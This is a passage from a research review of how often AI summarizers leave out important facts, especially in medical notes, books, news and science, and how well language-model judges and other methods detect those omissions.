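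Models that reason before answering generally wrote more complete summaries than similar models that don't, but not more faithful ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.7% for completeness and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.1%, but R1's faithfulness was slightly lower, so a comparison based only on faithfulness would not show the benefit of reasoning.

### Medical records and notes

Two recent medical datasets label sentences in the source. OmitEHR's labels record whether clinicians' summaries covered each sentence. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead labels what a machine's summary omitted. GPT-5 used a human-written summary as a guide to judge which source sentences were important, then judged which of those the machine's summary failed to cover. Its dataset has about 2,100 documents in five collections.

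By this definition, 9% of source sentences were omissions in radiology reports and 61% were in the notes behind hospital discharge summaries. Those notes averaged about 359 sentences, so roughly 219 would count as omissions from a summary of about 36 sentences. No summary of that length could cover most of them, so the labels seem to mark which sentences were relevant rather than which ones the reader needed in such a short summary.

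GPT-5 applied the definition about as consistently as clinicians did. On records of hospital stays, its omission labels matched those of two clinicians with an F1 of 0.80, and the clinicians matched each other at 0.85. On conversations between doctors and patients, the figures were 0.66 and 0.72. Bedi and colleagues made this comparison on only 46 documents.

The human-written summaries that guide such labels also have gaps. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. In the first collection, 56% of all discrepancies, material or not, were missing facts. Some of these omissions were probably reasonable, since a concise note needn't repeat everything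 a patient said, but the rest make the notes unreliable as references.

Fox and colleagues therefore repaired the notes using lists of facts from the transcripts, and then removed one fact at a time. This produced 298 notes with a known omission, each paired with a version that still has the fact. About half of the notes with omissions still contain a fragment or second mention of the removed fact, as often happens in real notes. Removing every trace was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed verification. Karkehabadi and colleagues made their 80 pairs of meeting summaries similarly, using fixed rules to delete one fact from each reference summary.

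Fox and colleagues also graded how serious each omission was. Two language models that graded the same facts without instructions had an agreement score of only 0.18, barely better than chance. Two models from different companies reached 0.66 with a written rubric, but they graded a different set of facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement.

*One note in three* (2026), a companion audit of three commercial programs that write notes from consultations, uses the same three grades. A critical error could plausibly change treatment or safety, a supporting one makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and a peripheral one has no plausible consequence.

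### Is omission undermeasured?

The table compares the datasets by what they label and who did the labelling.

| Dataset | Sources | Size | Unit labelled | Who labelled | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLDS | Five kinds of dialogue | About 359,000 summaries | Utterance in the source | A program; people checked 1,000 summaries | No |
| UniSumEval | Nine domains | 2,025 summaries | Key fact | Models listed facts; crowdworkers vetted and matched them | No |
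| MSumBench | Six domains, two languages | 2,250 summaries | Key fact | Models listed and vetted facts; crowdworkers matched them | No |
| OmniCSEval | Six kinds of conversation | 50,400 summaries | Key fact | Models; people reviewed doubtful facts | No |
| CARE | Five kinds of medical text | About 2,100 summaries | Source sentence | GPT-5; clinicians checked 46 documents | No |
| OmitEHR | Hospital records | 5,000 admissions | Source sentence | GPT-5-mini; clinicians checked 300 sentences | No |
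| Karkehabadi and colleagues | Meetings | 80 pairs | Deleted fact | Fixed rules | No |
| Fox and colleagues | Medical consultations | 298 pairs | Deleted fact | Models; a physician checked a sample | Three grades |
| *One note in three* | Medical consultations | 565 notes | Error found in a note | A review panel | Three grades |

Until about 2024, omission received less attention than hallucination. Lee and colleagues compared ten earlier benchmarks for evaluating summaries. Six measured only faithfulness, one measured only coverage, and three scored several qualities. Yet Zou and colleagues noted in 2022 that human evaluations had found most errors in dialogue summaries to be omissions.

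The datasets that covered omissions were not much smaller than the rest. In Zhou, Li and colleagues' list of earlier benchmarks, two that measure only faithfulness have 120 and 280 dialogues, while UniSumEval and MSumBench, which also cover omissions, have 100 and 75. A smaller set of labels can also contain more errors. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports 124 omissions among 3,368 labelled mental-health chatbot replies and 87 hallucinations among 4,418.

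Omission no longer lacks labelled data. OmitEHR alone has 2.9 million labelled sentences, though hospital privacy rules keep them from the public. Human judgements about which omissions matter are still scarce. Models or programs produced most of the labels in the larger datasets, and people checked small samples. UniSumEval, MSumBench and OmniCSEval give every key fact equal weight, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

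Only two of the nine datasets grade the severity of omissions, and both cover medical consultations. Fox and colleagues created the omissions in theirs on purpose, so it can be used to test a detector but not to measure how often summarizers make serious omissions. The other, *One note in three*, grades omissions made by products in use.

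## How often do summaries leave out something serious?

Doctors who check AI-written medical notes usually find more omissions than hallucinations, but they grade a larger share of the hallucinations as serious. Researchers have also measured omissions in summaries of books, document collections, news and science, mostly without grading them for harm. Published omission rates range from under 1% to over 80%, partly because the studies count different things.

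### One set of errors, several rates

Suppose a hospital has a model summarize ten reports like the one on the infusion pumps. Each report has 200 sentences and ten key facts, and each summary has ten sentences. Checkers find five unsupported sentences, each in a different summary. They also find that four of the summaries leave out ten key facts between them. Each missing fact takes up two sentences of its report.

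| What the rate measures | Omissions | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences checked | 20 of 2,000 source sentences (1%) | 5 of 100 summary sentences (5%) |
| Share of key facts | 10 of 100 (10%) | does not apply |
| Share of summaries with at least one | 4 of 10 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Average number per summary | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Omissions look one-fifth as common as unsupported claims in the top row and twice as common in the bottom row. Dividing by source sentences makes omissions look rare because a source is longer than its summary, and the longer the source, the rarer they look. Counting affected summaries treats a summary that omits five facts the same as one that omits a single fact. None of these rates indicates whether any of the missing facts was as serious as the failed alarms.

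Hallucination rates vary for similar reasons. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, notes that published rates run from 1.47% to 61.6%, so an average would mean very little. It also cites a review of 30 medical summarization studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

### Notes of medical consultations

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, graded both hallucinations and omissions for harm. They ran 18 experiments, each using GPT-4 to write notes on 25 consultations, most of them mock appointments with a family doctor. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors checked each sentence of the note against the transcript, then searched the transcript for relevant sentences that the note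 had left out. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (0.65%) | 286 (0.58%) |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of a single error, since 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But there were nine times as many omissions, so the notes had more than three major omissions for every major hallucination. This doesn't show in the per-sentence rates, which are slightly higher for major hallucinations than for major omissions. The true ratio may be somewhat lower than three to one, because a single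 missing fact can take up several sentences of a conversation and be counted more than once.

The two kinds of error also tend to occur in different parts of a note. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which often contains instructions for colleagues or the patient. About 30% of all hallucinations contradicted a relevant fact from the consultation. Of the major omissions, 55% concerned the problem that brought the patient in, and another 35% concerned medical history, medication, or family and social background.

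The number of major omissions depended heavily on the prompt. In one series of experiments, Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in a fixed set of fields. When they added rules about headings and style, including an instruction to record every important negative finding, such as the absence of fever, major omissions fell from 61 to 0 over 25 notes, and hallucinations fell from 4 to 3. Having GPT-4 first extract a list of facts from the transcript made the notes worse, with 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations, compared with 24 and 4 under an ordinary structured prompt.

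The overall rate of 3.45% is therefore an average over the prompts the team happened to try. The best results may also overstate the model's performance, because the researchers repeatedly revised their prompts using the same small set of consultations. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the starting prompts came from its product.

Doctors leave things out of their notes too. Asgari and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Moramarco and colleagues, which found an average of 4 omissions and 1 error per human-written note. Notes by BART, a much older model, averaged 6.6 omissions and 3.9 errors. GPT-4's 1,712 omitted sentences come to 3.8 per note, about the same as the human figure, and one of its best prompts lowered this to 2.2. But the two teams may have counted differently. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes for a direct comparison, the clinicians hallucinated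 slightly more than the model but omitted less.

### AI scribes in the clinic

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note. According to *From authoring to editing* (2026), a proposal for training doctors to review these drafts, most error rates for scribes come from validation studies rather than ordinary use. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They scored each type of error they found by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

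| Severity | Notes with an omission | Notes with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 45 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 |
| 4 or 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 64 (18.0%) | 41 (11.5%) |

One draft with a score of 5 omitted a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Another, with a score of 4, left out the patient's comments about weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. In 9.3% of the notes, the scribe made a third type of error, misattributing or wrongly including something that people had actually said.

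As in the GPT-4 experiments, omissions were more common and hallucinations were worse on average. About 22% of hallucinations scored 4 or 5, compared with 11% of omissions. But here serious hallucinations slightly outnumbered serious omissions, 9 to 7, whereas Asgari and colleagues found far more major omissions than major hallucinations.

The method probably explains part of the difference. The Davis physicians gave each note a single score for omissions, however many they found. They typically reviewed a draft about four hours after the visit and did not have to compare it with a transcript, so they may have relied on memory to spot omissions. In an experiment by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians who reviewed medical summaries without help highlighted only 50.4% of the labelled omissions. The 18% from Davis is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

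Seven serious omissions in 356 notes is a rate of 2%. If that rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 150 drafts would have had one. The figure is rough, because the physicians were volunteers and most rated fewer notes than Taylor and colleagues had asked for. It also applies to drafts, which doctors are supposed to correct. Doctors left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data exactly as the scribe wrote them. Those drafts may have needed no changes, but *From authoring to editing* points out that published research does not show whether reviewing doctors catch the errors.

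*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) found that the most common omissions by the scribes it tested were psychosocial context (such as stress at home), normal findings, and symptoms that the patient had described. If a note leaves out a normal heart finding, the next doctor cannot tell whether anyone examined the patient's heart.

### Summaries of hospital records

A chart summary may have to condense weeks of notes, not just the single conversation a scribe works from. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), Kahl and colleagues collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on summaries generated inside a hospital's record system. The comments were mostly positive. By Lin and colleagues' count, the physicians reported 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. One hallucination was potentially dangerous because the summary described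 the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was recorded as "moderate".

Kahl and colleagues' physicians recorded about 0.3 omissions per summary. The clinicians who tested OmitEHR on summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed 5.6 per summary, or 18 times as many. The documents, models and tasks all differed. Kahl and colleagues' physicians wrote down whatever they noticed, while the clinicians testing OmitEHR judged sentences that programs had already picked out. The 5.6 figure may be an undercount because it covers only OmitEHR's ten top candidates for each summary, although it could have been inflated if some of those sentences repeated the same fact.

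Frequent omissions do not always make a summary dangerous. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams et al., 2025), reviewers compared GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits with the original doctors' notes. They found an omission in 47% of the summaries and a hallucination in 42%. The average harm score was 0.57 out of 7, and only three errors reached 4, the level for potential permanent harm.

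A trial at Stanford Health Care had a similar result with a newer model. The medical reference service epocrates reports that a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries overnight for ten weeks in a unit staffed by 11 hospital doctors, who could use, edit or ignore them. According to the technology company Okoone, the system wrote 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges, and the doctors' feedback indicated that 88% posed no risk even without editing. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) calls the summaries safe, with rare errors. Yet TechTarget reports that the researchers described high omission rates as the biggest obstacle to the tool's success. Both can be true if most of the omissions were minor. The doctors were also caring for the patients, so they were better placed to fill the gaps than a family doctor who receives the finished summary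 a week later.

Models sometimes do as well as doctors overall. In a blinded study of 100 discharge narratives, reported by the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, reviewers had no preference between the physicians' versions and the models'. The models omitted more and made more inaccurate statements, but the physicians were just as likely to hallucinate.

### Where omissions are not the main problem

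*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe that uses both visual and audio input on simulated interviews about patients' medicines. Of the 2,160 data points checked, such as a drug's name, strength or dosing directions, the scribe entered 36 wrongly and left out 10. Nine of the wrong entries were dates of birth, but one recorded no known allergies for a patient who was allergic to prawns.

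The task probably accounts for much of this. A medication history has a known set of fields, so the scribe doesn't have to pick out what matters, and an empty field is easy to spot. The fixed fields in Asgari and colleagues' best experiments may have helped for the same reason. The number of omissions also depends on how errors are classified. The researchers counted the prawn allergy as a wrong entry, but a doctor reading the record would be missing the same fact as if the scribe had left the field blank.

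In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records. They rated the AI summary higher overall than the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases. One reason in those cases was that the AI had not omitted important information, while some of the clinicians' summaries lacked detail and one had a significant omission. This explanation covers only the cases where the AI summary was rated higher, so it doesn't show that the AI omitted less overall.

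### Books

Summaries of novels have to leave out much more. In *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), five models summarized 26 novels published in 2023 or 2024, too recent for the models to have learned them from training data. The novels averaged about 121,000 tokens and the summaries about 600, so each summary had to drop more than 99% of the text. Kim and colleagues hired 14 people who had already read the books. These readers checked 3,158 claims one by one and commented freely on each summary as a whole.

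| Model | Claims rated faithful | Summaries criticized for factual errors | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 58.3% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 80.8% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 69.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 69.2% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 84.6% | 65.4% |

These models are now old, but the table shows how using different denominators can mislead. When factual errors and omissions are both counted by summary, readers complained about errors more often for three of the five models, including Claude 3 Opus. Omission looks like by far the larger problem when errors are counted by claim instead, because only 9% of Claude 3 Opus's claims fell short of being faithful, while 52% of its summaries drew a complaint about omissions.

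Nobody graded the omissions for severity, but many were clearly not just matters of taste. Depending on the model, between 33% and 65% of summaries lacked key events. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left a crucial character out of 23% of their summaries. These shares are minimums, because the comments were open-ended and, as Kim and colleagues note, readers did not list every omission.

### Large document collections

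People can disagree about which events in a novel are key. *Summary of a Haystack* (Laban, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by planting the facts that a summary should include. Language models wrote ten collections of about 100 documents each, on topics such as students preparing for an exam, and every planted fact appeared in at least five documents. A model then received a whole collection, averaging 93,000 tokens, and a question such as what the students say about managing stress. Its answer earned 100 points for each relevant fact it fully covered, 50 for each it partly covered and 0 for each it omitted. An answer that fully covers one of three facts, partly covers another and omits the third scores 50%.

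When the models read the full collection, coverage ranged from 44.5% for Cohere's Command-R+ to 76.2% for Claude 3 Opus, with GPT-4o at 66.1%. Two people who were given only the relevant documents wrote ten summaries and covered 74.5% of the facts. Under the same condition, the best models of 2024 covered more, with Claude 3 Opus at 81.4% and GPT-4o at 76.6%. People did better on the combined score only because they cited their sources more accurately.

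The test is easier than most real work, though. The prompt told each model how many points to make, which a user who hasn't read the documents couldn't do. The question also narrowed what the models had to look for, and the planted facts were repeated. In real work, the failed pump alarms might appear only once, with no question pointing to them.

For more recent models, the best evidence on summaries of long or multiple documents comes from ratings instead of counts. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The five datasets include very long documents, sets of news articles and European laws. Three crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities, without knowing who had written it.

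Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, and raters preferred them to a given model's 66% to 90% of the time. The models' summaries were longer relative to the source, so they didn't seem less informative for lack of space. The people probably chose their content better or fit more into each sentence. Even half a point is a modest gap on a five-point scale, and we can't tell from it whether the models left out anything serious or just made duller choices.

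### News

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study that builds on earlier research by the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They judged the answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether they gave key context.

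The EBU's press release reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, but this is not an omission rate. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers and major accuracy problems 20%, while the release's key findings give no separate figure for missing context. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

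The assistants seem to have improved. The BBC found significant issues in 51% of answers in February 2025, and the comparable figure in the later study was 37%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. These totals combine several kinds of fault, so omissions could have stayed level while sourcing got better. The assistants were also answering questions, not summarizing a given article. When an answer lacks context, the model may have read the relevant fact and left it out, or its search may never have found it. Only the first is a failure of summarization, but both leave the reader equally misinformed.

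### Science

Summaries of scientific papers often leave out the limits on a finding, as LLaMA's summary of the dulaglutide trial did. Peters and Chin-Yee analysed nearly 5,000 summaries that ten models wrote of abstracts and articles. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that up to 73% had inaccurate conclusions. The percentage counts whole summaries, so one overly broad sentence is enough for a summary to be counted as inaccurate.

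In a direct comparison with human-written summaries, the models' odds of making a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high. The ratio of frequencies is smaller and depends on how often human summaries had the fault. If 10% of them had it, about 35% of the models' summaries would, 3.5 times the human rate. If 40% had it, the models' share would be about 76%, less than twice the human rate. The difference is large in either case, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

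Models told to be accurate were about twice as likely to overgeneralize as models simply asked for a summary, Live Science reports. Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 from early on that accuracy was vital, but the big reductions in omissions came with more specific instructions, such as to preserve quantities and always state whether the patient has drug allergies. Similar instructions for science summaries might tell the model to keep the dose, the length of the trial and the group of patients. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using lower temperature settings, which make a model's choice of words less random, and testing how accurately models generalize.

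Dropping a qualifier can come close to making an unsupported claim, so one team could classify these errors as omissions and another as unsupported claims. The teams would then report different proportions of the two for the same summaries.

The harm also depends on the reader. Scientists often write sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" without saying how many people benefit or which ones, and models frequently copy this style. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such sentences differently. A cardiologist may know the missing limits from experience, but a patient may think the drug is certain to work for them.

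## Can a model find what is missing?

Language models can find some of what a summary leaves out, but they are usually better at spotting statements the source doesn't support. To check Summary B's claim that a neighbouring hospital uses the pump software, a model can search the report for that hospital and find no mention of it. Summary A omits the alarms, and nothing in it points to them. To find that omission, the model has to read the whole report, work out which facts the head of nursing needs, and look for each of them in the summary.

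*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes the same difference in answer keys, which are meant to list every acceptable answer to a question. Suppose a reviewer can always tell whether an item belongs in the key, but has time to check only some of the possible items. The reviewer can expose any wrong item in the key with one check, but has to think of a missing item before checking it. Unless the reviewer knows how many items there should be, the key could always lack one that the reviewer hasn't thought of.

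A summary's source narrows the search, because anything missing from the summary must be somewhere in the source. But models can struggle even when there is very little to search. In one test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a set of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked it to review a list that should have contained every word that fits the rule. They had added two wrong words to some lists, removed two right words from others, and left the rest correct.

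| | Wrong words added | Right words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that GPT-5.1 corrected | 94.3% | 63.6% |
| Rate of the same kind of edit on correct lists | 64.0% | 54.4% |
| Difference | 30.3 points | 9.2 points |

GPT-5.1 added words to complete lists almost as often as to incomplete ones, and the 9.2-point difference could be due to chance. Most of the paper's tests ran without step-by-step reasoning, but when GPT-5.1 had to write such lists itself, low-effort reasoning raised its score from 67% to 98%, probably because it let the model test the words one at a time.

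If reviewers mostly catch errors in what is written, a review stage can make a text more accurate without making it more complete. Removing unsupported claims would correct Summary B but leave Summary A unchanged.

### AbsenceBench

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find deletions when they don't have to judge importance. A program deletes about 10% of the lines in a document. The model receives the original and the shortened version, and must list exactly the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks use poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and proposed code changes from GitHub. For poems, the model is told that a student is reciting from memory and may have skipped some lines.

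The score is F1, so a model can't do well by copying the whole original. The table gives results for some of the 14 models.

| Model | Average | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2% | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6% | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 73.5% | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
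| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 30.4% | 38.7% | 29.5% | 23.1% |

Models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting any, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because these lines stand out in a poem or a program, while the text around a deleted line may still read smoothly.

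Scores on poems fell as the text got longer, even though the two versions of a document together averaged only 5,000 tokens, which is short for these models. Length accounted for about 55% of the variation in poem scores, compared with 19% for numbers and 8% for code. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect that a model can keep copying once it has found the start of a long gap, but has to start again at each scattered one. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 7.9% but used about 8,000 extra tokens per task, nearly three times the length of the average document.

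Fu and colleagues attribute the results to attention, a mechanism in transformers, the design behind almost all language models. Attention weighs the tokens in a text and draws on the most relevant ones, but a deleted line leaves no token to weigh. To test this explanation, the researchers marked each gap with the words "missing line". The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. Marking the gaps with a row of underscores helped less.

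The experiment fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A marker gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows where to look, which would help any reader. The missing line is also still in the original, so the model has its tokens and must detect that the line has no counterpart in the second text.

Newer results also suggest that the limit is not fixed. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) had AI agents rebuild the AbsenceBench benchmark in two ways and ran both versions on Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025. In both versions, it scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code changes it scored 23.4% in one version and 44.7% in the other, so the code scores seem to depend heavily on the set-up. The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash first at 71.2%, which understates what models can now do with poems and numbers.

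Even a perfect score would not show that a model can find a serious omission in a summary. As Fu and colleagues point out, a simple program could solve their tasks by comparing the two texts line by line. Suppose the pump report has 200 sentences and each key fact takes up two of them. Summary A conveys six key facts, which take up 12 sentences, so a complete list of what it leaves out would have 188 sentences, only two of them about the failed alarms.

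### Comparing probabilities

In translation, almost everything in the source should survive, so finding the gaps is most of the work. Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, use a method called contrastive conditioning to find gaps without a reference translation. A translation model can estimate how probable a given translation Y is for a given source X:

score(Y | X) = (1/|Y|) × Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

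Here |Y| is the number of tokens in the translation and yᵢ is the i-th token. A program deletes one phrase at a time from the source and recalculates the score. If the score rises, the translation fits the shortened source better than the full one, so the program flags the phrase as untranslated. In one example, a German translation leaves out the English words "after landing", and deleting those words from the source makes the translation more probable.

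Vamvas and Sennrich compared the flags with errors that human annotators had marked. The table also includes a second detector, which they trained on artificial omissions.

| | Share of flags that were right | Share of omissions found |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive conditioning, English to German | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained detector, English to German | 40.3% | 6.1% |
| Contrastive conditioning, Chinese to English | 25.8% | 62.0% |
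| Trained detector, Chinese to English | 49.6% | 9.4% |

Contrastive conditioning found more omissions but raised more false alarms. Some of these apparent false alarms were real errors that the annotators had missed. Language experts examined the flagged phrases and judged that 39% of those in the German output and 20% of those in the English output were badly translated.

The method transfers poorly to summaries because it assumes that the output should convey the whole source. Deleting the failed alarms from the pump report would probably not make Summary A less likely, but neither would deleting the licence fee or anything else the summary leaves out. Even a flawless version of the method would flag all 188 sentences, and only about 1% of them concern the alarms. The related measure by Karkehabadi and colleagues alters a fact in the source instead of deleting it, and it avoids this problem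 only because someone first chooses the fact to test.

### Critiques written by models

Another approach is to have a model describe a summary's faults in words. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to do this by imitating human-written critiques. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, the story is about a quiet king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique says the summary should mention the video game.

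Saunders and colleagues then asked people to find as many faults as they could in summaries of longer passages. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the model. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more faults, though many of the extra faults were minor. Most of the critiques were about missing content, and the increase was also largest for faults of that kind.

Some of the summaries contained a fault that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. People found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. They don't seem to have accepted bad suggestions, because the summaries' writers judged about the same share of critiques valid in both conditions (71% and 73%).

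Even the models of 2022 could name missing content, which helped human checkers. But almost every summary leaves something out, so a critic who always asks for one more detail will often be right. Naming the detail that matters is harder, and even with help people missed more than half of the planted faults. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognize a poor summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. Given only a low score, the head of nursing would not know to ask about alarms.

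### Are judges less reliable on completeness?

Fox and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly, using their pairs of medical notes that differ by a single error. A model judge scored both notes in each pair, and they counted how often the flawed note got the lower score. Guessing would give 50%. They tried eight simple judge designs with a GPT model and repeated two of them with a Gemini model.

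| Judge | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, eight designs | 79% to 94% | 50% to 63% |
| Gemini, two designs | 95% and 96% | 55% and 68% |

In practice, a judge sees a single note, without a correct version to compare it with. The GPT design that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the correct ones, which is little better than chance. When the prompt also asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness, the judges flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the correct notes.

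These GPT judges had to answer without reasoning first. Reasoning raised one judge's result on omissions from 57% to 67%. It also improved detection of added and altered content, and the gap between that and detection of omissions seems to have widened, though this test included only 20 pairs with added or altered content.

Results from other studies are mixed. On UniSumEval, Lee and colleagues found that the best model judges agreed with people fairly well on faithfulness and completeness, with correlations of up to 0.68, but less well on conciseness, with correlations of no more than 0.51. *CREAM* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.95 for GPT-4o's completeness scores on short news summaries when people supplied the key facts, but only weak agreement on summaries of meetings. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), model judges rated the completeness of medical chatbots' answers. On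 one dataset they could hardly distinguish the answers that clinicians considered complete from the rest, and on the other they did only slightly better.

Lee and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Fox and colleagues because they describe different tasks. The summaries in UniSumEval vary widely in coverage, so a judge can rank them fairly well without noticing any particular gap. The paired medical notes differ in one fact out of about 38. A judge could therefore be good enough to compare two summarizers and still miss that a particular summary leaves out the failed alarms.

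People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and did about equally well on omissions and false statements. The task was different, so this doesn't show that physicians would beat a model judge on medical notes.

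### When the judge overlooks the same facts

A judge is least useful when it tends to overlook whatever the summarizer overlooked. Suppose each of them misses an important fact with probability p, and r is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss the fact is:

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If the summarizer and the judge each miss a fact 10% of the time and their misses are independent, both miss it 1% of the time, so the judge catches 90% of the summarizer's omissions. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss it 5.5% of the time, so the judge overlooks 55% of the summarizer's omissions, even though its overall miss rate is still 10%.

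The risk is most obvious when the same model writes the summary and judges it. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated the completeness of their own summaries higher than other models did, and *CREAM* found a strong bias of this kind in meeting summarization. A model may prefer its own wording. It may also have the same idea of what matters when it writes and when it judges, since each judge in the *Red Teaming Framework* test first extracted its own list of claims from the article. GPT-4o extracted an average of 22 claims per article and a Gemma model 14, so completeness scores from different judges are not directly comparable.

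A judge from another company may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors if they shared a developer or a base architecture, which is a reason to switch companies. But it also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend as capability increased. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. These papers mostly studied tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions and picking the better of two answers, so the correlations could be higher or lower when judges look for missing facts.

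### Turning the search into lookups

The best reply to all this is that a model can list the key facts before it sees the summary and then check the summary for each one, so the judge doesn't have to search for gaps. Song and colleagues do much the same with key facts from a reference summary. A question such as "Does the summary say that two alarms failed?" gives the judge something definite to look for.

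Fox and colleagues built a program that lists about 39 facts from the transcript of a consultation, without access to the note, and then checks whether each fact is in the note. In 79% of pairs of notes, it gave the lower score to the note with the omission, compared with 53% to 65% for the best ordinary judge on the same pairs. About a third of the improvement came from having the list, and the rest came from judging each fact separately.

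Averaging those verdicts loses much of the information, because one missing fact hardly changes the average. Correct notes conveyed 95.3% of the listed facts on average, compared with 92.9% for notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues got better results by flagging a note whenever it lacked a fact that the program had graded critical. They also tested a single prompt, written by an automatic prompt optimizer, that has the model list the facts and then check them. It worked well only when the model had room to reason.

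| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% |

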